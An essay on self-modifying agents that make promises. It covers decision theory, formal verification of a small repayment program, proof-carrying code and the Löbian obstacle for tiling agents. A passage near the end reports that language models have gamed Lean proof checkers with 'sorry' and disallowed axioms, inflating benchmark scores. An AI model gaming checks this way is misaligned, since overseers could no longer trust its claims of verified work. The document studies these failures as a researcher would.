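Demski proves this as a theorem for a version of the theory in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes rewrites, there is another policy with the same outward behaviour and no rewrites. For instance, instead of changing its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot pretends to use the iron and then acts as the changed robot would have. If the two policies always have the same value, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

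Demski calls the condition in the last sentence policy fairness, and the loan can easily violate it. The counterpart may be able to check a short successor that sends 6 on every run, but an entire updateless agent is far too complicated to check. Only the short program then gets the loan, even though the two would behave identically. An updateless promiser already intends to repay, but it still has a reason to rewrite itself, because the rewrite lets the counterpart see that it will.

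Knowing that the promiser is updateless is not enough to make lending safe for the counterpart. Suppose the promiser believes that the counterpart can't read it at all and lends with some fixed probability *q*. Keeping the money is then the better policy, with an expected payoff of 10*q* against 4*q* for repaying. The counterpart would therefore also have to know what the promiser believes about the counterpart's ability to read code. A successor that repays on every run holds no such beliefs, so the counterpart has less to find out.

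Choosing whole policies doesn't solve retro blackmail either, as long as the agent still evaluates each policy by its causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent should treat its choice as the output of an algorithm, so that everything running the same algorithm, including the researcher's copy, chooses the same way. Such an agent patches, because it sees only two possibilities in the table above, which are to patch and lose nothing or not patch and lose 100. But they also report that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to formalise what would happen if an algorithm gave an output it does not in fact give.

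Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on both ideas in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their agent, Fiona, refuses to pay $1,000 to a blackmailer. They argue that she wouldn't want to switch briefly to causal reasoning after receiving the blackmail letter, because she expects that an algorithm that did so would attract more blackmail. They know of no fair problem in which such an agent would want to change its decision procedure.

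Critics think this stability is not worth the harm it can lead an agent to accept. In a case that *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* adapts from the philosopher William MacAskill, you must take one of two open boxes. If you take the right one, you will have to do a few hours of cleaning. The left one contains a live bomb, which a predictor put there because it expected you to take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Taking the left box is the better policy because it almost always avoids the cleaning. A functional agent therefore takes it, even though it can see the bomb, and burns to death. The post's defence is that a person might do this out of loyalty to an earlier commitment, even if the choice itself is irrational.

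### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can accept nearly everything above about the value of binding. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees that anyone who can bind themselves to one box before the prediction should do so. But binding, as he understands it, turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. The automaton doesn't decide to take one box, so it can't be an example of a rational decision to do so. On this view, rational agents might well end up with the million even though it is never rational to decide on one box.

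This fits the loan well. The promiser makes one decision, to install the successor, and that decision is right by causal reasoning. The successor later sends the 6 without weighing any options, so the theory has no irrational decision to explain.

The fact that an agent would benefit from becoming a certain kind of agent also doesn't show that agents of that kind choose rationally. If a lender lent money only to agents that always pick the option that comes first alphabetically, an agent could gain by adopting that rule, but nobody would take this as evidence that the rule is rational.

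Schwarz makes a similar point with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon again sets out a box with $1,000 and a closed box, but it puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it has found that you would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should now take both. People committed to taking one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and people disposed to take both get $1,001,000. So if you don't know what you will face, whether to bind yourself in advance depends on which predictors are more common. A reader answered that in everyday life others often reward people for being trustworthy, while demons of the second kind are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so everyday cases may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

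The reader's point seems right for the loan, where the lender has an obvious motive to favour borrowers who repay, since it would soon run out of money if it preferred those who default.

The reply is harder to accept when the promiser can't rewrite itself, or when its counterpart reads only the old code. A causal theorist has to say that such a promiser is rational but unlucky. Greene suggests that the disagreement is about what to vary in a thought experiment and what to hold fixed. If we hold the loan fixed and vary only the act, keeping the money beats repaying by 6. If we vary the promiser's decision theory and let the counterpart respond to it, an agent that repays beats one that keeps the money by 4. Both results are correct, but they are answers to different questions. The second is more useful for someone deciding what kind of agent to build, and causal theorists can agree, since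 building an agent is also an act.

### Resolving and rewriting

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to bring the two questions together. In a 1986 passage that Greene quotes, he holds that a disposition to choose is rational if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. He then argued that choices which express a rational disposition are themselves rational. Gauthier's promiser adopts a disposition to keep agreements with partners who can recognise this disposition, and it repays because repaying follows from the disposition. It could still keep the money, but Gauthier claims that doing so would be irrational. Schwarz would deny this.

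Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) shows how difficult it can be to rely on resolve alone. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will read your intention at midnight, and if you have it, you will be paid before the time comes to drink, whether or not you then drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this now, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do it. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, however large the reward, because intentions depend on reasons for the act itself.

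Kavka ruled out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging an outside penalty for not drinking, and a rewrite would be a trick of this kind. An agent that can install a successor that drinks at the set hour doesn't have to persuade itself that drinking will be reasonable. It only needs a reason to install the successor, and the million dollars is a reason. Whether the successor *intends* to drink matters in Kavka's puzzle because the billionaire pays for the intention. Intention doesn't matter in the loan, because the 6 units are worth the same to the counterpart whether or not the sender acts out of conviction.

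So an agent that makes a promise by rewriting itself doesn't need Gauthier's more contested claim. It need only show that adopting the disposition is rational, and causal theorists accept this when the counterpart reads the new code. But the agent loses the ability to reconsider, which a resolute agent keeps. Someone who had merely resolved to drink the toxin could still stop on learning that the vial contained a lethal poison, whereas a successor programmed to drink at three o'clock will drink whatever is in the vial. The agent therefore has to anticipate such cases before it rewrites itself and include them in the specification.

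## Writing the new code and proving that it keeps the promise

Once the promiser decides to install a successor that repays the loan, it has to write the successor's code and convince the counterpart that the code works. This example is simple enough to work through in full, with a one-sentence specification and an eleven-line program.

### The loan program

The specification is: "If the counterpart lends 4, the program makes an irrevocable transfer of 6 to the counterpart by the end of day DUE, whatever requests it receives before then." The transfer must be irrevocable so that the money can't be taken back the next day. The program below is meant to meet this specification. In it, := assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left.

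```
 1  receive 4 from the counterpart
 2  pay 4 to the project
 3  balance := 0
 4  for day = 1 to DUE:
 5      if the project pays in 10 today:
 6          balance := balance + 10
 7      for each of today's first 100 requests to spend x:
 8          if x > 0 and balance − x ≥ 6:
 9              pay x;  balance := balance − x
10  pay 6 to the counterpart, irrevocably
11  hand control back to the old program
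```

The rest of the promiser manages the project and can ask this program for money at any time. Line 8 grants a request only if at least 6 will be left in the account.

The proof uses an invariant, which is a statement that is true when a loop begins and stays true each time round. This one has two parts:

- The variable *balance* equals the money in the account.
- Either the project has not paid in yet and the balance is 0, or it has paid in and the balance is at least 6.

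The invariant holds at the start. The promiser had no money before the loan, and it has received 4 and paid out 4, so the account is empty and line 3 correctly records 0.

Every step preserves the invariant. When the project pays in, the account and the variable both go from 0 to 10. When the program grants a request, both fall by *x*, and line 8 ensures that at least 6 remains. When it refuses a request, nothing changes. Before the project pays in, the balance is 0, so subtracting any positive *x* gives a negative number and the program refuses the request at line 8.

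The invariant also implies repayment. If the project has paid in by the end of day DUE, the account holds at least 6, and the transfer in line 10 goes through.

This last step assumes that the program reaches line 10, which the invariant can't prove. The program does reach it, because the loop runs DUE times and handles at most 100 requests a day. Without that limit, requests could keep the program in lines 7 to 9 indefinitely, and the 6 would stay in the account and never be sent.

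Without the condition "x > 0", a request to spend −5 would pass, and line 9 would raise the recorded balance by 5 although no money had arrived. A later request could then take the real account below 6. A programmer could easily leave the condition out because it looks superfluous, but anyone writing the proof would discover the mistake at line 9, where the first part of the invariant would fail.

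Mistakes of this kind are common in real software. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). Missing checks on user input were among the main faults that the proof exposed in the kernel's algorithms.

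### What the proof assumes

The proof shows that the program repays if the project pays 10 into this account by day DUE, nobody else can draw on the account, and the bank carries out its transfers. The counterpart has to judge these conditions for itself, because they depend on things outside the code. If the counterpart thinks the project has less than a 2/3 chance of paying in on time, it should refuse the loan however good the proof is.

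A promiser might offer a simpler program without the test in line 8, along with a valid proof that "if the account holds at least 6 on the due date, the program pays 6". The promiser could then spend everything the day before, and the proof would still be valid. The test in line 8 prevents this spending, so the proof doesn't need an assumption that the promiser can easily make false.

The assumption about the project may also be wrong, because the promiser manages the project and might tell customers to pay into a different account. A careful counterpart would want an arrangement that lets customers pay only into the original account.

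### Why the promiser supplies the proof

The counterpart cannot have a general tool that determines whether any given program repays, because Rice's theorem rules it out. For any program *Q*, one can write a new program that runs *Q* and then pays 6. The new program pays if and only if *Q* finishes. A tool that could always determine whether a program pays could therefore always determine whether a program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

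The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the loan, because the loan has a deadline. A counterpart with unlimited time could run the program on every possible sequence of requests up to day DUE. But a 30-day loan with 100 requests a day, each a 32-bit number, has 2^96,000 possible sequences, which is too many to run, while the invariant covers all of them in a few lines.

Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for all programs. The promiser needs a proof for only one program, which it writes itself. The counterpart can refuse to lend to any program without a valid proof. It will turn away some programs that would have repaid, but it doesn't need to lend to them.

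The promiser can make its task easier by choosing code that is easy to prove things about. The seL4 team made some 500 changes to its specifications and design during the first stage of the proof, and about half of them served only to make verification easier. AI systems that write proofs also benefit from planning ahead. *P³* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8 percent of 189 small programming tasks when it wrote the program first and the proof afterwards, and 72.0 percent when it planned both together.

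A more drastic choice is to use a programming language in which every program is certain to finish. *Strongly-normalising agents*, a short unfinished draft by Bak, sketches self-modifying agents that work in such a language. Proofs in the language are also programs, and a checker can always decide whether a proof is valid. The restriction would not limit the loan program, which has to finish anyway.

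Computer security offers a precedent for having the promiser write a proof and the counterpart check it. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described how an operating system could safely run code from an untrusted source. The system publishes a safety policy, and the code's supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code.

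*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) uses a formula called the verification condition to tie the proof to the code. A fixed procedure computes this formula from the machine code. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer computes the formula and proves it. The consumer computes it again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves this same formula.

If someone alters the code on the way, the formula normally changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still works, the altered code is safe too, so the consumer doesn't need a signature or need to know who wrote the code. One of Necula's examples is a hand-optimised machine-code routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The producer marks the loop's invariant in the code, and proving the formula then takes the same three steps as the loan proof.

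In the loan example, the counterpart would publish the specification, and the promiser would send back a program with its invariant and proof. The counterpart would have to trust only its own specification and a simple checker.

Proof-carrying code is not enough for the loan, for two reasons. Necula's theorem guarantees the right final result only if the program finishes, so the promiser would also have to prove that the program reaches line 10. Necula also assumes that the consumer runs the code on its own machine. Since the promiser runs the loan program, the counterpart needs separate evidence that the promiser is running the code that the counterpart checked.

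### When the code can change

The loan proof applies only to the eleven lines as written. If the rest of the promiser can overwrite them, the proof stays valid but may not describe the code that runs.

Most program verification methods assume that code in memory never changes. In 2007 Cai, Shao and Vaynberg published a logic for machine code that drops this assumption and treats instructions like any other data in memory. For each jump, the proof must establish which instructions will be at the target address when the jump happens. The logic also has rules for reasoning about one part of memory at a time, so what has been proved about other regions still holds after a write to one of them.

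For the loan, this would add a third part to the invariant: "The memory that held these eleven lines still holds them." Each of the machine's instructions that writes to memory would then need a proof that it writes somewhere else.

Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* applies formal proof to a program that generates machine code while running and then executes it. The paper's model of the processor includes the instruction cache, a small fast memory that may still contain old instructions after new ones have replaced them in main memory. The processor could therefore still be running parts of the old program after its successor is in place. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes a program that automatically extracts facts about memory safety from self-modifying code, proves that program correct, and reports running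 it on several of Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's examples.

A compiler generates new code by a fixed rule, so a single proof about the rule can cover everything it will generate. An agent that invents its successors has no such rule, so it can either make itself unable to change the repayment program or check each successor as it invents it.

#### Freezing the repayment program

In the first design, the promiser makes the repayment program unchangeable, along with everything that guards it, including the memory protection, the key that authorises payments, the clock, and the code that loads the program after a restart. The rest of the promiser can rewrite itself freely, because it can only send requests for money, and the proof already covers every possible request.

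Verified operating systems use the same separation. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a theorem about xv6, a small kernel for teaching operating systems. The theorem allows a user to run any unverified program in a restricted environment. The program can print anything on the screen, but it can't damage the kernel or change any files except those that were already open to it.

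Frozen code can't adapt, however. If the bank changes its payment format a week before the due date, line 10 will fail even though both parties want the payment to go through. The promiser could allow for this by letting the counterpart approve repairs, which would be as harmless to the promise as letting the counterpart postpone the debt.

#### Putting a gate in front of rewrites

In the second design, every rewrite must pass through a routine called a rewrite gate. The promiser submits a new program and a proof that this program will repay the loan if it takes over now. On day 20 of the loan, for example, the proof might have to start from a balance of 7 with ten days to go. If the proof is valid, the gate installs the new program. Otherwise the old program keeps running.

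The proof check that Fallenstein and Soares give their agent would not make the promiser keep its promise, because it compares actions by the agent's own utility, which is higher if the agent keeps the 10 than if it repays. A check that protects the counterpart has to require the promised act itself, whatever the promiser now prefers.

The gate must also check the successor's own gate. A successor that contained the eleven lines but accepted any later rewrite could be replaced by a program that doesn't repay. But a proof that the successor's gate will accept only reliable programs must establish that proofs nobody has written yet can be trusted, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this.

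Both designs treat many rewrites alike. A successor gets through a gate most easily if it keeps the same repayment program behind the same guards, because the promiser can then reuse the old proof. The promiser needs a new proof only when it changes the protected code, which the frozen design forbids.

The work needed for a new proof depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it disturbs. In seL4, a small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. But when the developers added a new kind of access right, changing less than 5 percent of the code, re-verification took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort. The change had broken properties that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

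AI systems may reduce this work. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that AI agents rewrote existing programs to run faster and produced machine-checked proofs that the new versions were correct. Freezing still seems better for a month-long loan because it leaves less to prove, but a promise that must last for decades probably needs a gate.

### What such proofs cost

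The seL4 kernel is the usual example of how much work verification used to take. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the original proof was 200,000 lines long, for 7,500 lines of code. Klein and colleagues put the effort at 2.2 person-years to build the kernel and 20.5 to prove it correct, including 9 for general tools. They estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take 6 person-years. In the longest stage, 80 percent of the work went into establishing invariants. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, as the team added security properties and kept up with changes to the kernel.

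For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had AI agents write the proofs:

| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 2009 | 2026 |
| Code verified | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Proofs written by | People | AI agents directed by people |

The xv6 proof goes down to the machine code, whereas the original seL4 proof stopped at the source code. People guided the agents with instructions about three times as long as the resulting paper, but nobody had to read the 1.6 million lines because a proof checker verified them. Nobody had designed xv6 for verification, and the project found 11 bugs in it.

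The xv6 theorem would not be enough for a lender, because it specifies which outputs the system may produce but doesn't require the system to produce any. A borrower that had proved only this much about its program could fail to repay on the due date and still be within its guarantee.

The work of proving small programs correct has shrunk so much that it hardly matters. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (September 2025) gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which automatic tools fill in much of the proof, and on 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to supply more of it.

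About a year later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs for every theorem in another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The result comes from a company that verifies code for customers. The company says it doesn't yet know how well the method carries over to specifications written from scratch, which is how the parties to a loan would have to write theirs.

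Larger programs remain harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 collections of code, each with many parts that had to work together. The best agent wrote and fully proved 27 of them, but it proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building up the shared intermediate results they needed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, estimates that the cost fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

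If one unit in the loan is worth $1,000, the promiser stands to gain $4,000. That gain would not justify twenty person-years of work on a proof, but it could justify spending a dollar or even a few hundred dollars. So it still makes sense to keep the repayment program small, even if the rest of the promiser is enormous.

### How a proved program can still fail

The specification may be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark of 161 programming tasks and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. A specification can easily omit a requirement. For example, one specification for a bank's ledger in *Vero* requires a new account to have a balance of zero. Taken alone, it would allow a program that empties every other account whenever someone opens a new one.

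A proof can be valid even when the specification is wrong, so the seL4 developers still test verified code to check that the specification describes what they intended. *The Prover Is the Judge* also mentions defects that only test cases, trials with other systems or human review of the specifications could catch. Before lending, the counterpart can try to write a program that meets the specification and still cheats. If it succeeds, the specification needs another clause.

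A false assumption about the world shows up only when the program runs. If the project is late, line 10 tries to send 6 from an empty account, even though every line of the code is correct. The program could warn the counterpart as soon as the project fell behind, but the warning would not recover the money. The seL4 project has also found faults outside its proof. Its developers report no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use, but they have found small ones in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers.

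There may also be ways to reach the money or the code that the proof doesn't cover. A second program may hold a copy of the payment key, or someone may restart the machine from another disk. The money could then disappear while the repayment program's records showed nothing unusual. In xv6, a user can overwrite the program that reads typed commands. The theorem still guarantees that the kernel is undamaged, but it no longer specifies what appears on the screen. An intact kernel would likewise be little help to a lender if someone had overwritten the repayment program. The counterpart should ask for a list of everything that can move money out of the account or write to the protected memory, and compare it with what the proof covers.

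Finally, the checker may accept something that isn't a proof. An error in the checker itself would show up if it accepted a proof that 0 equals 1, or if a second, independently written checker rejected a proof that the first had passed. But often the problem is what the rules around the checker allow. Lean lets an author add new axioms and write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen submissions for such tricks, including some they had seen language models use. Ye and colleagues also screened for a Lean feature that can make the proof apply to one definition while the computer runs another.

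*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, its agent solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules but only 89 once proofs that used disallowed axioms no longer counted. A promiser that could gain 6 by cheating would have good reason to look for gaps in the rules, so the counterpart should choose the checker and the permitted axioms itself.

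## When the new code goes on rewriting itself

A promiser that puts a gate in front of its rewrites will usually want to use the gate more than once. It may find a better way to run the project on day 3 of the loan and another on day 11. The simplest gate relies on one fixed proof system, T, which could be Peano arithmetic or ZFC:

```
1  run the repayment program
2  if the promiser submits a program P and a text X:
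3      if X is a valid proof in T that P keeps the promise:
4          hand control to P
```

"Keeps the promise" has to cover everything that happens after P takes over, including whatever later programs do.

Suppose the promiser submits a P that manages the project better and has an identical gate. A proof about P must cover two cases. If P stays in control until the due date, the loan program's invariant shows that P repays. If P hands control to a later program Q, it does so at its own line 4, so T proves that Q keeps the promise. The proof about P must then infer that Q keeps the promise from the fact that T proves it. Anyone who trusts T will accept this inference, but T cannot prove that it holds for every Q unless T is inconsistent.

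### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A proof system can express statements about its own proofs for the same reason it can express statements about programs. The course notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* give the construction. A mechanical procedure can check whether the number *n* encodes a proof of the statement with code *m*, so arithmetic has a formula for this relation, and the system can prove the right answer for any particular *n* and *m*. "S is provable" then means that some number encodes a proof of S.

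Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Such a system can't prove its own consistency, expressed as the statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem is more general. If T proves "if S is provable in T, then S", then T already proves S. So T can prove that its proofs of S are reliable only when it can prove S anyway. Taking S to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's theorem, because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable".

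Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves "if S is provable in T, then S", and add the denial of S to T as a new axiom. The larger system proves that T doesn't prove S. It also proves that if T doesn't prove S, adding the denial of S to T can't cause a contradiction. So the larger system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. This means the denial of S contradicts T, so T proves S.

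The step missing from the gate is "for every program Q, if T proves that Q keeps the promise, then Q keeps it". Let Q be a program that plainly keeps all the money. T can prove that Q breaks the promise, so with the missing step it could also prove that it contains no proof that Q keeps the promise. Since an inconsistent system proves every statement, T would have proved its own consistency, which a consistent T can't do.

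The difficulty arises even when an agent only builds an assistant to help it reason. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may act only once it has proved some statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Even with an exact description of how the assistant works, the machine can conclude only that A is provable. To establish A, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it can already predict the result. A gate can check a proof submitted today in the same way, but it can't check the proofs that its successor will accept next week, because nobody has written them yet.

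### An agent that compares rewrites with a fallback

The obstacle isn't peculiar to promises. Fallenstein and Soares ask whether their agent, which departs from its fallback only with a proof in T that it will do no worse, can approve an action that replaces it with another agent of the same kind. The new agent has its own fallback and checks proofs in a system T′. The proof would run like this:

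1. The value of the rewrite is the expected value of what the successor does after its next observation.
2. If the successor always took its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the present agent's fallback.
3. Whatever the successor observes, its action is at least as good as its own fallback.

Together these show that the rewrite does at least as well as the present fallback. The first two are assumptions about the world. The full version of the first also allows for the chance that damage to the agent stops its program from determining its next action. The agent has to derive the third from the successor's code. The successor either takes its fallback, in which case its action and its fallback are equally good, or takes an action that arrived with a valid proof in T′ that it is at least as good as the fallback. So the third holds if whatever T′ proves is true, and the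 present agent has to prove within T that whatever T′ proves is true.

If T and T′ are the same system, T would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. A system can have an axiom stating that its own proofs are reliable, but by Gödel's theorem such a system is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, meaning that the fallback is the worst policy available.

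If T is ordinary ZFC, the agent lacks the axiom and can't approve the rewrite by this argument, even when the rewrite is obviously safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted agents that could build successors indefinitely, as identical tiles cover a floor. The first requirement Bak quotes from the draft is an endless series of agents, each trusting mathematics at least as strong as a given system.

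### What the counterpart can still trust

The counterpart can reason outside T. It may accept that T is consistent because, for instance, mathematicians have used T for a century without finding a contradiction.

If T is consistent, then every promise it proves of the form "at every step, the action complies" is true. Suppose T proves that a program complies at every step, but on some run the program breaks the promise at step 5,000. The run up to that point is a finite computation, so T can also prove, step by step, that the program breaks the promise. T then proves both a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

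The loan fits this form because it has a due date. If the 6 has not gone out by the end of day DUE, the run's record up to that day shows the breach.

A promise to repay "some day" doesn't fit, because no amount of waiting can refute it. Suppose a program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic and pays 6 when it finds one. It will never pay, because Peano arithmetic is consistent. But if we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the extended system proves that the program will pay. The extended system is still consistent, since otherwise Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, which it can't.

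So if the promise has a date and the counterpart accepts that T is consistent, the counterpart can trust the first rewrite that passes the gate, because the proof checked at line 3 covers P and everything that P leads to. But T can't prove its own consistency, so there will never be a valid proof for a P with the same gate, and the gate rejects a successor that the counterpart would accept. Under this rule, the promiser can only adopt successors that make no further rewrites, or whose own gates rely on a weaker proof system.

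### The danger of too much self-trust

Giving an agent the missing step anyway and hoping that it never runs into the contradiction can go badly wrong. Fallenstein and Soares show this with a simple case. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, which is its fallback, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code.

Suppose the agent does nothing now. At the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it eventually. If it trusts its later proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it can safely wait. The same reasoning works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. This problem is called the procrastination paradox. A borrower with no repayment deadline could delay forever in the same way, proving each day that it would eventually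 repay.

By this argument, the agent can always leave the task to the next step, so it never has to act. A deadline fixes this. On the last day the agent has no next step to rely on, so it presses the button then if it hasn't already.

An agent that uses plain ZFC also presses the button as its fallback, because it can't trust its own later proofs and so can't justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see an advantage in the Löbian obstacle and warn that a solution to it must not bring the paradox back.

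Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a logic in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Another proposal uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracles. According to a comment under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, both are candidate ways to let agents trust their successors, but both fail the button test.

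### Stacks of proof systems

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Fallenstein and Soares describe a construction from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which T0 is ZFC and T1 is T0 plus axioms that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 extends T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0 and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

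The promiser has to decide at the start how many rewrites it may need, and the counterpart has to accept the strongest system in the stack. To show that all these systems are consistent, Fallenstein and Soares assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that ZFC can't prove there is one, but many set theorists accept the assumption.

Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory, and it is for an agent that expects to improve itself indefinitely, but it suits the loan much better. A promiser that rewrites itself at most once a day for 30 days needs 30 levels above the lowest system. Because the loan has a due date, each level only has to add the axiom that the level below is consistent. The lowest system can then be Peano arithmetic, and a counterpart that accepts Peano arithmetic as sound can accept every level.

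Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented one level of such a stack in software in 2015, and they too had to assume a large cardinal. Their tools for HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic, can derive a statement from a proof that the statement is provable.

#### Sequences without a bottom

An agent that needs unlimited rewrites would have to use a stack with no lowest level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried a sequence in which each system states that everything the next one proves is true. Each definition refers to the next and the chain never ends, so it isn't obvious that the definitions describe anything. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that they do.

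But these systems prove falsehoods. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem that if each system in an endless series proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains the ordinary numbers followed by extra "numbers" that are larger than all of them. A system with only nonstandard models might prove that the agent presses the button at some step, even though the agent never does, because in those models the step is one of the extra numbers.

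Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids this by asking for less. Each system in the sequence only has to prove that the next one is consistent, which is enough for promises that hold step by step. The system numbered *n* is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom:

> If *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then system *n* + 1 is consistent.

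For any particular *n*, such as 12, system *n* can check mechanically that *n* doesn't encode such a proof. System 12 can therefore prove that system 13 is consistent. This lets an agent that uses system 12 approve a successor that uses system 13, which can approve one that uses system 14, and so on without end. None of the systems can prove that no *n* encodes such a proof, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

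Gödel's theorem does not make this sequence inconsistent. To see why, suppose ZFC contains a contradiction, and the first number to encode one is a million. The axiom of system 1,000,000 then adds nothing, so that system is just Peano arithmetic. System 999,999 is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on down to system 0. ZFC can prove that every system in this finite stack is consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then system 0 is consistent".

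If system 0 were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by checking the contradiction, and could then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, system 0 is too, and so are all the others. The sequence is like a finite stack whose lowest level is at the first contradiction in ZFC, so it has no lowest level if ZFC is consistent.

Each system proves slightly less than the one before. For example, system 12 proves that system 13 is consistent, but system 13 can't prove its own consistency. Fallenstein shows that this loss doesn't build up. From some point on, all the systems have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength.

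For the counterpart, this means accepting that ZFC is consistent and choosing a promise that, if broken, would be visibly broken at a definite step. The agent's own goals can often take this form too. If the agent discounts the future, everything after a given date is worth at most some known amount, which shrinks as the date gets later. Fallenstein and Soares use this to turn "this action is at least as good as the fallback" into a claim that a finite calculation would refute if it were false.

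No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent systems in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from this known result. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency because it also rules out proofs of some false claims about what eventually happens. Fallenstein's sequence avoids the limit because each system proves only that the next is consistent. An agent that wanted its successors to inherit the stronger guarantee could not use a program to generate the sequence of proof systems.

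### Changing what permits an action

Weaver keeps a single proof system for all the agents and changes what they may act on. He adds a symbol for "assertible", which means roughly that a perfect rational justification exists. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference.

Without that rule, the system can safely prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Consider the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". If it holds, then it is assertible, which contradicts what it says, so the system proves that it does not hold. With a rule for going back, the system could also prove that the sentence is not assertible. That is what the sentence says, so the system would contradict itself.

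Weaver then allows an agent to act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. The machine with the assistant can now use the assistant's report without checking the proof.

A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the first agent has to accept all its later judgements in advance. Weaver's solution uses layers of assertibility, such as "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". The first agent must prove that its action leads to the goal with *k*₁ layers, its successor with *k*₂ layers, and so on, where each *k* is exactly one larger than the next. The first agent can approve the second because the second has one fewer layer, which makes its standard stricter.

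A sequence of ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever, so these *k*s aren't ordinary numbers. Weaver suggests thinking of *k*₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He admits that this is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as usually posed, has a standard solution.

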